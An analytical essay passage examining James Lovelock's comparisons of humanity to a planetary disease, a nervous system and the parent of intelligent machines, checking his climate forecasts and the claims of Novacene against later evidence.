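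In *The Earth is about to catch a morbid fever* (2006), a newspaper article, Lovelock presented himself as a "planetary physician" with bad news for the patient's family. He compared the world's climate centres to a pathology laboratory, whose results showed that the Earth would soon enter a fever lasting as long as 100,000 years, followed by a state like a coma. In *The Revenge of Gaia*, published the next month, he named the cause as "a plague of people". He thought sustainable development had come too late to help, like giving up smoking after a diagnosis of lung cancer. He also suspected that the Earth was now elderly and less able to recover than before. Yet he ended the article by saying that humans are "not merely a disease", since they also serve the planet as a nervous system.

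In *The Vanishing Face of Gaia* (2009), Lovelock again described humanity as an infection. Arthur Magazine (2009) quotes him as saying that humans became the Earth's infection "a long and uncertain time ago" and that the infection became irreversible with the Industrial Revolution. According to Residua's *Polyanthroponemia* (2009), he dated its beginning to the first use of fire and tools. In a passage from the same book, quoted in Britt's *Die, Humans! Is Mother Nature Sick of Us?*, Lovelock also compared the Earth's illness to polycythaemia, a condition in which a person has too many red blood cells. He called the illness "polyanthroponemia", meaning that humans had multiplied until they did more harm than good.

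### Four different illnesses

Lovelock moved between these comparisons as if they were interchangeable, but a doctor would treat the four conditions in different ways.

| Comparison | What has gone wrong | Treatment it suggests |
|---|---|---|
| Infection | An organism from outside has invaded the body | Destroy the invader, or reach a lasting truce with it |
| Tumour | The body's own cells have escaped the controls on their growth | Remove the cells, or restore the controls |
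| Excess of red blood cells | The body has too many of a useful kind of cell | Reduce the number and keep the rest |
| Fever | Body temperature has risen in response to something else | Find the cause, and cool the patient if necessary |

In *Gaia Infiltrata*, the economist Károly Henrich (2002) objects that humans are not outside aggressors, as the comparison to an infection implies, because they evolved within the living world and still depend on it. If they are parasites, he argues, they resemble certain parasitic plants that attack their own shoots because they cannot distinguish them from other plants' shoots.

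The comparison also makes symbiosis look easier than it is. Some infections become milder because strains that kill quickly have less chance to spread, but this selection needs many hosts. Humans have only one planet, so natural selection cannot make them less harmful in this way, and they would have to choose symbiosis deliberately. Henrich thinks even that is too ambitious and would settle for "prudent parasitism", in which people take no more than the living world can bear.

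A tumour grows from the body's own cells, so the comparison better fits humanity's origin. It also fits the steady expansion of land use. By Henrich's figures, farmland grew from 2 to 11.3 per cent of the Earth's usable land between 1700 and 1980, while woodland and forest shrank from 46.6 to 37.9 per cent. Tumours form when genes that promote growth overpower genes that restrain it, and Henrich infers that societies should strengthen whatever restrains their growth.

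Human numbers do not follow the pattern of a tumour, however. MacDougall notes that a tumour is usually fatal after 37 to 40 doublings from a single cell, and that the human population passed 32 doublings in 1978, at 4.3 billion. Thirty-seven doublings would make 137 billion people. Almost fifty years after 1978, the population has not completed its 33rd doubling, and its growth rate has more than halved since the 1960s.

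The comparison with red blood cells is the kindest of the four and the least famous. Because a body needs red blood cells, the comparison implies that humans do the planet some good and that there is a right number of them. Common Dreams' *We Are Breeding Ourselves to Extinction* (2009) reports that Lovelock thought the Earth had about seven times as many people as it should. That would make the right number roughly one billion, the population in 1800, when in his view careless habits still did little harm.

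The number of people is a crude measure of the harm they do, though. Henrich cites estimates that the average American needed more than ten hectares of land and sea to supply what they consumed, and the average Bangladeshi less than one. At those rates, one billion people living like Americans would need more land and sea than seven billion living like Bangladeshis.

Fever, unlike the other three conditions, is a symptom, and Lovelock gave it two different causes. In 1995 he blamed small, regular changes in the Earth's orbit and tilt, which ended the last ice age long before industry existed. In his view, humans had merely added greenhouse gases at a bad time. By 2006 he blamed humans for the fever itself. The two accounts are compatible if humans are making an existing fever worse, but in that case removing their pollution would not cure it.

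His technical proposals mostly treated the symptom. In 2007 he and Chris Rapley, then head of the Science Museum in London, suggested using vertical pipes to bring nutrient-rich water to the ocean surface, where algae would take up carbon dioxide and perhaps help clouds to form. They called this an emergency treatment for "the pathology of global warming", according to *In the media*, a page of press extracts on Lovelock's website. In *A geophysiologist's thoughts on geoengineering*, Lovelock (2008) compared all such attempts to cool the planet to medicine in the nineteenth century, when doctors could relieve some symptoms but understood few of the causes.

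### What health means for a planet

Calling something a disease requires some idea of health, and Lovelock had defined health before he called humans a plague. In *Geophysiology* (1986), he measured the health of a self-regulating system by how well it resists disturbance and how quickly and smoothly it returns to normal.

He illustrated this with a version of Daisyworld in which rabbits eat the daisies and foxes eat the rabbits. As the sun brightens, four disasters each kill 40 per cent of the daisies. The temperature recovers each time, but less well as the system approaches the limit of what it can regulate.

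The definition works for Daisyworld, where the normal state is obvious, but it is harder to apply to the Earth, which has had many normal states. If Lovelock was right in 1995 that health means an ice age, then the Earth has been ill for the whole of civilisation, and a full recovery, which few people would want, would put much of Canada and northern Europe back under ice. He preferred the cold state mainly because he thought it supported more life, but this may be true only of the sea, since ice and drought greatly reduced the forests on land.

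The hot state he feared is also hard to classify. He thought the Earth might return to the climate of 55 million years ago, and he described that prospect as a coma. Yet forests then grew close to the poles, and the first true primates appeared at about that time, so the state he called a coma was good for primates.

Oxygen, one of Ward's examples of life harming life, is the hardest case. If Lovelock had examined the planet when photosynthesising bacteria were first filling the air with oxygen, he would have had good reason to diagnose a plague. One kind of organism had multiplied, and its waste was destroying the conditions most others depended on. By his own measure, the planet never recovered, because the air never returned to its former state. But oxygen lets an organism get roughly fifteen times as much energy from the same sugar, and without it there would be no animals.

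Lovelock borrowed the word "homeorhesis" from the biologist Conrad Waddington to describe a system that evolves and then regulates itself around a new value. This lets Gaia theory count the arrival of oxygen as a stage of growth, but a hot Earth made by humans might then count as one too. In 1995 Lovelock himself expected the planet to move to a new stable state, fit for different organisms.

Something else must separate growth from disease, and there are three plausible candidates:

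- **How well the planet regulates itself afterwards.** The oxygen-rich Earth has stayed habitable for more than two billion years. Nobody knows how well a much hotter Earth would do, but Lovelock expected it to be stable.
- **How much life the planet supports.** Oxygen eventually made possible far more complex life, but only after an immensely long delay. The effect of humans over such a period is equally unknowable now.
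- **How well the planet suits the species already living there.** On this test the oxygen-producing bacteria did terrible harm, and humans are doing so now, at a speed that leaves most species little time to adapt.

Only the last test clearly supports a diagnosis of disease, and it measures harm to the planet's present inhabitants more than ill health in the planet itself. The geologist H. D. Holland made a similar point against Lovelock in 1984, when he wrote that the Earth is the best of all possible worlds only for those well adapted to its current state. In his foreword, Tickell describes humans as damaging Gaia's "present configuration" but doubts that Gaia herself is under threat.

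A more defensible version of the disease comparison would keep the first half of Lovelock's definition, resistance to disturbance, and drop the second, the return to normal. A planet would then be ill if it had lost some of its ability to regulate itself, whatever its temperature. Henrich describes a model by Werner von Bloh and colleagues that shows how this could happen. They gradually broke up the area where plants could grow on a flat version of Daisyworld. The temperature stayed almost constant until about 40 per cent of the area was lost, then rose quickly to around 50°C as the plants died out.

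Scientists could test that version of the comparison, and clearing forests could be a disease in this sense even if the climate had not yet changed. This version depends on the middle claim of Gaia theory, that life and its surroundings tend to stabilise themselves. If living things contribute little to the stability of the real climate, as Tyrrell thinks, people can harm one another and other species without making the planet ill.

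### Whether harmful species are doomed

Lovelock's statement that a harmful species is doomed does not follow from Gaia theory. Feedback harms a species only when it damages conditions it needs itself. For example, white daisies on a cold planet make it colder and so limit their own growth. But the bacteria that produced oxygen mainly harmed other species, and their descendants are still among the most abundant organisms in the sea.

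Even a species that harms itself usually becomes less common without dying out. The plankton that Kirchner described have been limiting their own growth for hundreds of millions of years. Lovelock's rule is true of a species that damages its own environment severely, faster than it can adapt, and everywhere at once. Humans might meet that description, but Gaia theory cannot establish this without evidence about climate and agriculture.

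The image of a missile is also misleading, because a missile has a target. So is the idea of an immune response, which Britt uses to explain Lovelock's thinking. The Earth has nothing that can recognise humans and attack them, as an immune system can with particular invaders. Heat, drought and rising seas affect every species, and people, unlike most animals, can irrigate, store food, move or build defences. Lovelock acknowledged in 2006 that Gaia would lose as much as humans or more, as whole ecosystems disappeared. Gray credits Lovelock with suggesting that climate change may be a mechanism by which the planet "eases its human burden". That idea has the same weakness, since many other species would probably disappear before humans did.

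By 2009 Lovelock himself expected some humans to survive, so he no longer thought that Gaia would eliminate the species.

### Blame, misanthropy and policy

If humans really were like microbes, they would not be to blame for harming the Earth, because a microbe cannot know what it is doing to its host. Lovelock sometimes wrote in this spirit, as in 2006, when he called it "ill luck" that people had begun to pollute when the sun was already uncomfortably hot. But he also held that humans have choices because they are sentient. MacDougall likewise observes that cancer cells cannot decide to spare their host, whereas people can change course. Any responsibility humans bear therefore comes from their ability to choose, which a disease lacks.

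The comparison also treats humanity as a single thing. In a passage of *The Vanishing Face of Gaia* quoted by the Los Angeles Times (2009), Lovelock names "too many people, their pets, and their livestock" as the root cause of the Earth's trouble. The philosopher John McMurtry, whose work Henrich discusses, also used the tumour comparison, but he identified the cancer as deregulated finance since about 1980, not population growth. Henrich replies that markets had been destroying societies and habitats for centuries before that. Lovelock and McMurtry use the same comparison but disagree about the cause, which suggests that it can illustrate a view about causes but cannot provide one.

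Critics have often called such language misanthropic. Mind Matters' *Humanity is Not a Terminal Illness* (2023) describes hatred of humanity as a long tradition among environmentalists, and cites the broadcaster David Attenborough's remark that humans are "a plague on the earth". It does not criticize Lovelock. In *Gray's Anatomy*, a review of John Gray's *Straw Dogs* for The Nation, Danny Postel traces Gray's talk of a "plague of people" to Lovelock and accuses Gray of "complete political passivity". If nature is being destroyed because a greedy primate has succeeded, as Gray claims, then polluting companies are no more responsible than anyone else, and there is little point in treaties or clean energy.

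This is a strong objection to Gray, but it only partly applies to Lovelock. He did rank the planet above its people. Green Prophet's *Scientist, Environmentalist and Eco-Prophet James Lovelock Issues A Final Warning* (2009) quotes his complaint that environmentalists had failed to see that harm to Gaia was "more serious than harm to humanity". In *Resurgence* he described himself as the shop steward of the bacteria, because so few others would speak for them. But he usually argued that people must look after the planet for their own sake, because they cannot survive unless it is habitable. In Barcelona he said that he was far from indifferent to human needs and wanted his grandchildren to have a future. He also put great effort into warning people, which suggests that he did not hate them.

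The philosopher Mary Midgley defended Gaia theory in a 2003 essay for the New Statesman. She argued that it corrects an unrealistic picture of humans as detached, all-powerful minds by showing them their place in a larger whole. She also thought it usefully countered the view, in both biology and politics, that life is nothing but competition between individuals. She does not mention disease in the essay, but her argument fits the comparison with red blood cells much better than it fits Lovelock's talk of invaders, because an invader does not belong to the whole.

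Calling humans a disease does not imply any particular policy. Common Dreams concluded that population control must come first, and reports that Lovelock thought other measures would fail without it. The remedies he proposed over the years were much more varied, and included eating less beef, protecting forests, building nuclear power stations, using much less energy and pumping water up from the deep ocean. If humans were treated strictly as microbes, the cure would be to kill them, which Lovelock did not propose. He based his policies on his views on energy, farming and climate, and used the medical language to convey their urgency.

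### The forecasts and how they stand

Lovelock's most alarming language came with definite predictions. In the 2006 article he wrote that temperatures would rise during this century by 8°C in temperate regions and 5°C in the tropics. He predicted that billions of people would die and that "the few breeding pairs" that survived would live in the Arctic. According to the Daily Mail's 2008 summary of his view, floods, drought and famine would cull the world's population by 2040. In his 2009 book, as Britt quotes it, he wrote that humans could do nothing to reverse the process and should prepare for life on a radically changed planet.

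Lovelock's figures are well above official projections. The tropics cover about 40 per cent of the Earth's surface, so if his figures were averages for the whole of each region, they imply global warming of nearly 7°C. If he meant only the land, which warms faster than the sea, the global figure would be perhaps 4 or 5°C. He was also counting from a world that had already warmed by nearly 1°C.

In November 2025 the UN Environment Programme projected warming by 2100 of about 2.8°C above pre-industrial levels under existing policies, or 2.3–2.5°C if countries carried out their pledges in full. In its 2021 report the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, gave a best estimate of 4.4°C by the end of the century for a scenario with very high emissions, with a very likely range of 3.3–5.7°C. On the milder reading, Lovelock's forecast therefore resembles the official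 worst case, but he presented it as what would happen.

His prediction of mass death looks weaker still. The world had about 6.5 billion people when he made it and has more than 8 billion now, and no official projection shows the population collapsing by the predicted date of 2040. In an earlier warning, he told The Christian Science Monitor in 1992 that all the tropical forests would be gone by 2010 if clearance continued at the same rate. Large areas have disappeared since, but most of the Amazon and Congo forests are still standing.

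In an April 2012 interview with msnbc.com, summarised in *In the media*, Lovelock, then 92, admitted that he had been "alarmist" about climate change and said that other commentators, including the former US vice-president Al Gore, had been too. His retraction applied to his forecasts, not to the theory behind them. In 2020 he still doubted that people could give up fossil fuels in time to prevent melting permafrost and shrinking Arctic ice from adding to the heat, and he liked the idea of a giant sunshade in space.

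The official projections are still worrying despite Lovelock's retraction. In Barcelona he had warned of a change as large as the one from the last ice age to the climate of a century ago, which climate scientists now estimate at about 6°C. Warming of 2.8°C would be nearly half that, and it would happen over a couple of centuries instead of several thousand years.

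## From disease to parent of the machines

Lovelock also compared humanity to the planet's nervous system, a kinder image than that of a disease. He introduced the comparison in his first book and returned to it in 2006, when he was most afraid of global heating. Over the next thirteen years he developed it into the claim that humans are the parents of a new kind of life.

### A nervous system for the planet

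The image depends on a very broad idea of intelligence. In *Gaia: A New Look at Life on Earth*, Lovelock (1979) defined it as the ability to answer questions correctly, especially questions that affect survival. By this definition, something can be intelligent without being conscious. An oven thermostat has a little intelligence because it detects whether the oven is too hot, and Gaia has at least as much.

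Humans add foresight to Gaia. A tree sheds its leaves before winter because of instructions in its genes, but someone leaving England for New Zealand in July can find out that it is winter there and buy warm clothes. Lovelock asked whether humans therefore "constitute a Gaian nervous system and a brain", and thought they were already beginning to function this way.

He gave two examples. If astronomers found an asteroid about a mile wide on course to hit the Earth, people might deflect it with rockets and hydrogen bombs. If climate scientists foresaw a severe ice age, industry might prevent it by releasing huge quantities of chlorofluorocarbons, which are powerful greenhouse gases. He thought temporary damage to the ozone layer would be trivial by comparison.

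In September 2022, two months after Lovelock's death, NASA showed that an asteroid can be deflected. It crashed a spacecraft into the small asteroid Dimorphos and shortened its orbit around a larger one by about half an hour. Lovelock's other example, using chlorofluorocarbons to prevent an ice age, has held up less well, since governments agreed in 1987 to phase out these gases to protect the ozone layer. Their agreement is a good example of humanity working as a nervous system. Lovelock's detector had shown that the gases were spreading, the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland had worked out the danger, and governments acted within about fifteen years. But humanity could also do harm in this role, and Lovelock's plan for preventing an ice age might have done so.

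In the January 2006 article that forecast billions of deaths, Lovelock called human civilisation a precious resource for the planet, because through it Gaia had seen herself from space. He wrote that people should be "the heart and mind of the Earth, not its malady". He also warned that anyone who tried to manage the air, oceans and land would be condemned to "the worst form of slavery". He compared the task to living with failed kidneys, in which a patient must constantly adjust the water, salt and protein that healthy kidneys would balance.

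This is partly consistent with the image. A brain does not consciously run the kidneys, so humans could be the planet's awareness and leave most regulation to forests and oceans. But humans did intervene in both of the 1979 examples, and Lovelock continued to propose interventions after 2006.

The comparison also exaggerates how much the planet depends on people. A human body dies without its nervous system, but Gaia, if it exists, survived without one for more than three billion years. Appleyard describes humans as Gaia's consciousness but adds that "she doesn't need us".

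### Invention as a faster evolution

The epigraph of *A Rough Ride to the Future* (Lovelock, 2014) is a remark by the philosopher Daniel Dennett that the planet has finally grown a nervous system, "us". Lovelock also describes humans as the source of a new kind of evolution.

Lovelock thought it began when Newcomen's steam engine started pumping water out of a coal mine. The engine produced about 4 kilowatts, could run for days, and was simple enough for others to copy. Drier mines yielded more coal, which could power more engines. Since then, people have picked the best devices of each generation and made more of them. Lovelock reckoned that parts of this process run a million times faster than natural selection, and asked how long it would be before the devices "begin to select themselves".

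His evidence for the pace was Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. He mistakenly wrote that nearly fifty years of this implied a thousand-trillion-fold improvement. Twenty-five doublings in fifty years would multiply the number of components by about 34 million. A thousand-trillion-fold increase would require doubling every year.

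He was also unsure how much the extra components helped. His word processor was only slightly better than the one he had used in 1981, so he guessed that performance rises as the fourth root of the number of components. By that rule, a computer with 34 million times as many components would be only about 76 times better. Word processing is a poor test, though, because the 1981 program already did most of what a writer needs. Five years later he was no longer so cautious. In *Novacene*, as Meehan Crist quotes it in the London Review of Books, he wrote that "Moore has been proved right" and expected that big steps in artificial intelligence would eventually take only seconds.

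### Innocent agents

Lovelock thought people had no reason to feel guilty about industry if it was a stage of evolution. In *A Rough Ride* he compared the damaged Earth to a building site, which rarely looks good even when the building will be fine, and to a caterpillar about to become a butterfly. Humans were "innocent agents" who had set off a chemical reaction between coal and oxygen without noticing. The philosopher Peter Godfrey-Smith, reviewing the book in the London Review of Books in 2015, took Lovelock to mean that the reaction was perhaps bound to happen. The Earth had stored both the fuel and the oxygen to burn it, and the reaction would start once an animal was clever enough to bring them together.

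Ignorance excuses Newcomen but not later generations. Lovelock himself noted that a few scientists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide might warm the planet. People have released more than half of all carbon dioxide from fossil fuels since 1990, when the UN's climate panel published its first report. Those who burned that fuel may have had few alternatives, but they or their governments had been warned.

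Lovelock wrote that humans "might have cause for pride" in having prepared the Earth for the next act of evolution. But if Newcomen deserves no blame for global warming because he could not foresee it, he deserves no credit for thinking machines either. Engineers who build such machines today know what they are trying to make, so they can claim some credit but must also accept blame for any harm they can foresee.

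Lovelock still used the old kind of comparison in the same book. He likened people to bacteria that warm a damp haystack until it bursts into flames, and said that humans and the Earth were both suffering from "planetary diabetes". He concluded that people were not yet intelligent enough to regulate themselves or the planet. As the Earth's nervous system, they could sense danger but could not be trusted to respond well, which left room for a more capable successor.

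### From hot machines to cool ones

In 2014, Lovelock had in mind a successor quite unlike the one in *Novacene*. He expected organic and electronic life to join through endosymbiosis, in which one organism comes to live inside another until the two become one. Margulis had argued that complex cells arose this way. African Business' *Gaia rights* (2014) quotes his evidence that the merger had begun: people were already putting electronic devices in their bodies that communicate wirelessly with technicians.

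He also imagined an electronic ecosystem. The Earthbound Report's *A rough ride to the future, by James Lovelock* (2014) describes its silicon leaves, which would turn sunlight into electricity, and its herbivores, which would use the electricity and recycle the leaves. Later forms might be made of graphene or diamond and withstand still more heat, so a hotter Earth would suit electronic life. Humanity's task was to survive long enough to produce it, if necessary as a few million people in air-conditioned cities. The review calls this a "bizarre change of direction" after two books of dire climate warnings.

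Other reviewers were kinder. Ridley, in *James Lovelock recants his alarmism*, welcomed the book as a return to good sense. Poole (2014), in *The Gaia guy*, summed up the book's view of humanity as "the John the Baptist species for the glorious robot future".

By 2019 Lovelock had reversed the part about heat:

| | 2014 | 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| The successors | A partnership of organic and electronic life | Beings made wholly of engineered materials |
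| The climate that suits them | Hotter than today's | Cool, as for organic life |
| Human-made warming | People can adapt to it | People should do what they can to limit it |

Lovelock's change of view on global warming affects his judgement of humanity. In 2014 he could count warming as part of the preparation for electronic life. In 2019 he thought it threatened the machines as well as the humans who would build them. Humans could therefore help their successors only by building them, and in the meantime were making the planet worse for them.

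### Three stages, or more

In a passage of *Novacene* reprinted in Nautilus' *Gaia's Got a Fever* (2025), Lovelock describes how his view of warming changed. At first he thought it would soon be catastrophic for humans and Gaia would "simply flick us aside". Later he thought people could manage the heat of the near future. Finally he came to believe they should do all they can to cool the planet.

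The account leaves out Lovelock's early confidence that the Earth would absorb pollution. He says that he expected catastrophe at first, but he came to that view after decades of work on Gaia.

He made the last change because he decided he had underestimated the danger of a warmer Earth. He had reasoned that the Earth survived temperatures about 5°C higher than today's some 55 million years ago, and that people live happily in Singapore, which is 12°C hotter than the global average, so a rise of 2°C could hardly matter. "But I was wrong," he wrote. He had not considered what would happen if an accident struck a planet that was already warm. A large asteroid or a huge eruption might kill much of the life that removes carbon dioxide from the air, and the survivors might be unable to stop the heating. He compared the Earth to himself at 99, when an illness or a fall that a young man would easily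 survive could be fatal.

This is the same idea as in his Daisyworld with rabbits and foxes, where each disaster did more harm as the system approached its limit. As a general point about regulated systems it is sound, but his evidence that the Earth is now in that position is weak:

- He wrote that asteroid strikes have become more frequent over the last 290 million years, so that we are three times more likely to suffer one than the dinosaurs were. But the dinosaurs appeared less than 250 million years ago, after the increase had begun, and lived with the higher risk too.
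- The asteroid that ended their reign 66 million years ago hit a planet several degrees warmer than ours. It caused a mass extinction, but the climate recovered.
- The Earth has aged little since then. The sun has brightened by roughly 0.6 per cent, which adds about 1.4 watts of heating per square metre. The carbon dioxide that people have added since pre-industrial times contributes more than 2.

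The last comparison weakens Lovelock's diagnosis of old age but supports his advice. Over any period people can plan for, human emissions will affect the planet's ability to survive an accident far more than its age will.

### Parents, midwives and redemption

In *Novacene* Lovelock celebrated the human age. Crist quotes him as rejecting the idea that the Anthropocene is "a great crime against nature". He called it a product of evolution and an expression of nature, and offered a "shout of joy" at the growth of knowledge it had brought. In his view, whatever harm humans had done, they had "redeemed" themselves just in time by acting as "parents and midwives to the cyborgs", who alone could guide Gaia through the coming dangers from the ageing sun.

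These passages are hard to reconcile. If the Anthropocene was no crime, humans had nothing to redeem. Calling it natural does not show that it was innocent, because in Lovelock's sense everything people do is an expression of nature, including murder. He seems to have wanted to say both that humans did nothing wrong and that they were forgiven. The metaphor of birth is also unsteady, since in the extract published by Nautilus humans are the parents but Gaia is the midwife.

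Lovelock relied most on a comparison with the first photosynthesisers, whose waste oxygen made animals possible. He wrote that humans play a similar part in preparing the next stage of evolution, and that they should feel "proud as well as sad". The oxygen story shows that a destructive change can have magnificent results, but not that a particular one will. Nobody watching the early rise of oxygen could have predicted birds. People are at a similar point with machines, so Lovelock was praising humanity for something that had not yet happened.

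Crist objects that Lovelock's view of history leaves no room for justice. If the Anthropocene is simply evolution at work, nobody has to ask which people caused most of the damage and which are suffering from it. Lovelock could reply that he was judging a species' role in a planet's history, not who owes what to whom. That is partly fair, but redemption is a moral word. People who caused the sea to flood a farmer's land owe that farmer something, and building a machine that may one day cool the Earth does not meet that obligation.

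### What humans are worth to Gaia

Lovelock's view of humanity changed a great deal between 1991 and 2019, but his way of judging humans changed much less. He usually valued them by what they do for Gaia. He saw them as a plague when he was thinking of the forests they cleared and the gases they released, and as a nervous system when he was thinking of telescopes and satellites. Once he believed that they would produce beings able to protect the planet, he saw them as parents. Even when he praised them highly in the introduction to *A Rough Ride*, it was for their "irreplaceable value to the Earth, to Gaia".

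Lovelock saw from the start that if humans are valued for their service to Gaia, a being that serves her better could replace them. In the 1979 book, he wrote that Gaia was now awake and aware of herself through humans, but that they were perhaps not the first species "destined to fulfil such a role, nor possibly the last". He was thinking of the sperm whale, because of its enormous brain, and thought that whales lacked only tools and a permanent store of knowledge. The idea that something else might take over from humans is therefore forty years older than *Novacene*, though thinking machines were a stronger candidate than whales.

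In his last years, Lovelock added a second measure of humanity's value, the understanding of the universe. Johnston (2016), in *Leading environmentalist James Lovelock*, quotes him as saying that if information is the basis of the cosmos, as some physicists speculate, "then our survival is crucial". This could give humans a value that does not depend on their usefulness to the planet. But machines could still replace them, since he expected machines to understand far more.

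### The article of November 2021

Lovelock did not sound reconciled with humanity in his last major newspaper article. The Guardian published it on 2 November 2021, during the UN climate conference in Glasgow, when he was 102. Mother Pelican's *4 BCE ~ The Beginning of the End of Patriarchy* (2021) reprints it in full. He described greenhouse gas emissions and the clearing of rainforests as "two genocidal acts", two years after denying that the Anthropocene was a crime. He called for a mobilisation on the scale of a war economy, more nuclear power and action on overpopulation, but did not mention intelligent machines.

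Lovelock ended the article with a threat that, unless people learn to live in partnership with the Earth, the rest of creation will "unconsciously move the Earth to a new state" in which humans may not be welcome. He wrote that Covid-19 "may well have been one negative feedback" and that "Gaia will try harder next time with something even nastier". His earlier writing had described humans as the disease, but in this article a disease acts against humans as if it were part of the planet's cure.

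Lovelock told the article to Jonathan Watts, who later became his biographer, so the exact words may be partly Watts's. It was also a short piece meant to alarm politicians, and Lovelock tended to be gloomier in newspapers than in books. But he had already suggested in the opening chapter of his 1979 book that pollution might trigger some compensating change, perhaps in the climate, that would be "good for the biosphere as a whole but bad for man". That book contains both the hopeful image and the threatening one, and Lovelock kept using both for more than forty years. He changed his mind about what humans might leave behind, but he never settled on a favourable view of what they were doing to the planet.

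The threat is harder to reconcile with his theory. Lovelock (2003) had defined Gaia as a system in which self-regulation emerges as organisms and their surroundings evolve together. That definition doesn't give Gaia the ability to try, fail and try harder. Tangermann, in *Famed Scientist Warns That Earth May Rise Up and Kill Humanity*, nevertheless took the article to mean that Gaia was about to return "with a vengeance". Williams (2021), in *Does Gaia want rid of humans?*, noticed the hint of purpose but thought Lovelock still believed that Gaia's responses were purely automatic.

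The claim about Covid can hold without assuming that the Earth acts on purpose. If growing numbers of people clear more forest and crowd into larger cities, they will meet more animal viruses and spread them faster, and the resulting deaths will reduce their numbers. That would be a negative feedback in the ordinary sense, but in this case it was very weak. The World Health Organization estimated that the pandemic caused about 15 million deaths in 2020 and 2021, but the world's population still grew by well over 100 million. Carbon dioxide emissions fell by about 5 per cent in 2020 and had almost recovered a year later.

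The claim that Gaia will "try harder" also assumes a response that strengthens the longer an error lasts. An engineer can build a controller that does this without consciousness, but it must keep some record of the error. The climate has a rough equivalent, because carbon dioxide accumulates and the harm to people grows the longer they delay cutting emissions. Pandemics have no equivalent, because natural selection favours viruses that spread well, and one virus's failure to reduce the human population does not make the next one deadlier.

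Godfrey-Smith's review of *A Rough Ride* explains why the mistake is tempting. Lovelock officially used "goal" to mean any state that a system reliably tends to reach. In a stronger sense, a system has a goal if design or selection has shaped it to produce a certain result. An animal's body has goals in this stronger sense, so when one defence fails it may well have others. Godfrey-Smith argues that the Earth has no such history, so finding one feedback that helps life is no reason to expect more. The selection by survival that Doolittle proposed might favour stable planets over immense periods, but it could not equip the Earth to respond to one troublesome species. Lovelock had good reasons to expect further pandemics on a crowded and warming planet, but none of them depended on Gaia responding to the failure of the last one.

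## What Novacene predicts, and the argument in eight premises

Lovelock left machines out of the 2021 article, but most of his 2019 book, *Novacene*, is about them. The book is short and discursive, and he qualified many of its ideas with "maybe" or "perhaps", but its main prediction and most of his reasons for it are clear enough.

### Three uses of sunlight

Lovelock divided the history of Gaia by what happens to the energy of the sun. Meehan Crist describes the three stages in London Review of Books' *Our Cyborg Progeny*:

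- The first photosynthesisers used sunlight to split water, and so turned it into chemical energy.
- From 1712, people with Newcomen's engine turned the ancient sunlight stored in coal into mechanical work.
- In the Novacene, machines will turn sunlight into information.

The last stage doesn't quite fit with the other two, because sunlight can power the processing of information but does not become information. A plant stores some of the sun's energy in sugar, and an engine passes some of the coal's energy on to a pump, but a computer gives off nearly all the energy it uses as heat.

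Lovelock also wrote in the same book that humans already turn sunlight into packages of information, according to Bio Based Press. As Crist notes, he expected nuclear power to fuel the growth of artificial intelligence, and nuclear power does not come from sunlight. The three stages are best read as a claim about what each age is good at, which is growing in the first, moving things in the second and thinking in the third.

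### From AlphaZero to self-design

Lovelock believed that the new age had already begun, and his evidence was AlphaZero, a program that plays board games. He explains why in an extract from the book reprinted in *James Lovelock at 100* (2019). In October 2015 AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that had learned partly from human games, beat a professional go player. Two years later its successor, AlphaZero, learned chess, go and shogi (Japanese chess) only by playing against itself, and within 24 hours it was better than any human. It examined about 80,000 chess positions a second, while the best conventional program, Stockfish, examined 70 million. Lovelock thought that AlphaZero must therefore have a kind of intuition. He credited it with superhuman ability and something close to "absolute autonomy".

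AlphaZero had real ability but only narrow autonomy. People wrote its learning program, gave it the rules of each game and supplied its chips and electricity. The rules also determine who has won, so the program could learn from millions of games without anyone scoring them. Few problems outside games can be scored so easily.

Artificial intelligence has since developed differently from how Lovelock expected. The journalist Powell, in *Cyborgs will replace humans and reshape the world, famed scientist says*, quotes Lovelock's belief that the new beings would start "from a blank slate", as AlphaZero did. Today's leading systems learned first from an enormous quantity of human writing and only then by trial and error, so they are much more familiar with human thought than his comparison with AlphaZero implies.

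Lovelock thought the crucial step into the Novacene was the use of computers to design and make other computers. He pointed out that no craftsman could build the central chip of a mobile phone by hand. That is true, but it shows only that engineers, who still decide what a chip is for, need computers to design it.

He expected the machines to take over those decisions too. What he called intentional selection would then replace natural selection. Natural selection depends on accidental changes in genes, most of them useless or harmful, and needs many generations to spread the few good ones. A machine that designs its own successor could correct faults as soon as it found them and add improvements on purpose.

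Lovelock nevertheless kept calling the process Darwinian. He told BBC Science Focus that the organism with the most offspring succeeds, and that this rule would probably apply to the machines as well. Machines with foresight might design successors that take care of the climate. But if other machines put their effort into copying themselves, the copiers would soon outnumber the rest, whatever anyone had intended. Lovelock's prediction depends on intentional selection prevailing over natural selection, and he did not explain why it would.

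### How much faster than humans

In the extract, Lovelock wrote that electronic life could in theory think a million times faster than humans, but that about 10,000 times faster was more realistic. He thought humans were faster than plants by about the same factor. To a machine at that speed, one second of human time would seem to last nearly three hours, and a minute's conversation about a week.

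His example of a flight to Australia does not match this figure. He wrote that the flight would be 10,000 times more boring for a machine than for a person, and would seem to take about 3,000 years. But the flight from Britain lasts roughly a day, and 10,000 days is about 27 years. Three thousand years is 1.1 million days, which fits the millionfold gain he had just called improbable. Perhaps he revised his estimate of the speed and forgot to update the example.

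Other figures in the book and interviews are just as uneven:

| Lovelock's comparison | Speed-up he gave | Speed-up it implies |
|---|---|---|
| A flight to Australia seems to last 3,000 years | 10,000 | About 1 million |
| A new machine "comes alive" in an hour, a child in a year or so | None | About 10,000 |
| Signals in copper wire and in nerves | 10,000 | About 2 million, for the fastest nerves |
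| A machine detects a change of light in a femtosecond (10⁻¹⁵ seconds), a single cell in one second | A million million | A thousand million million |

The errors matter little to his argument, which depends only on the machines being much faster than people. More seriously, he treated speed and intelligence as nearly the same thing. Stockfish examined 875 times as many positions as AlphaZero, his favourite example, but AlphaZero still won because it chose better positions to examine.

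Fast thinking also does little to speed up physical work. Lovelock acknowledged that the machines could move no faster than humans. A mine or a chip factory takes time to build however quickly its designer thinks, so machines that thought 10,000 times faster than people would not necessarily evolve 10,000 times faster than human technology.

The machines' speed might even weaken their interest in the climate. Lovelock thought the sun would not make the Earth uninhabitable for several hundred million years. At 10,000 times human speed, 500 million years would seem like five trillion. In the interview *At 100, James Lovelock Has New Ideas About Gaia and Earth's Future* (Powell, 2019), he said that the machines "may not worry" about something so distant. If so, the slow brightening of the sun gives them little reason to cool the planet now, and they would need a nearer danger to motivate them,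 such as human-made warming or a huge volcanic eruption.

### Gardens, pets and partners

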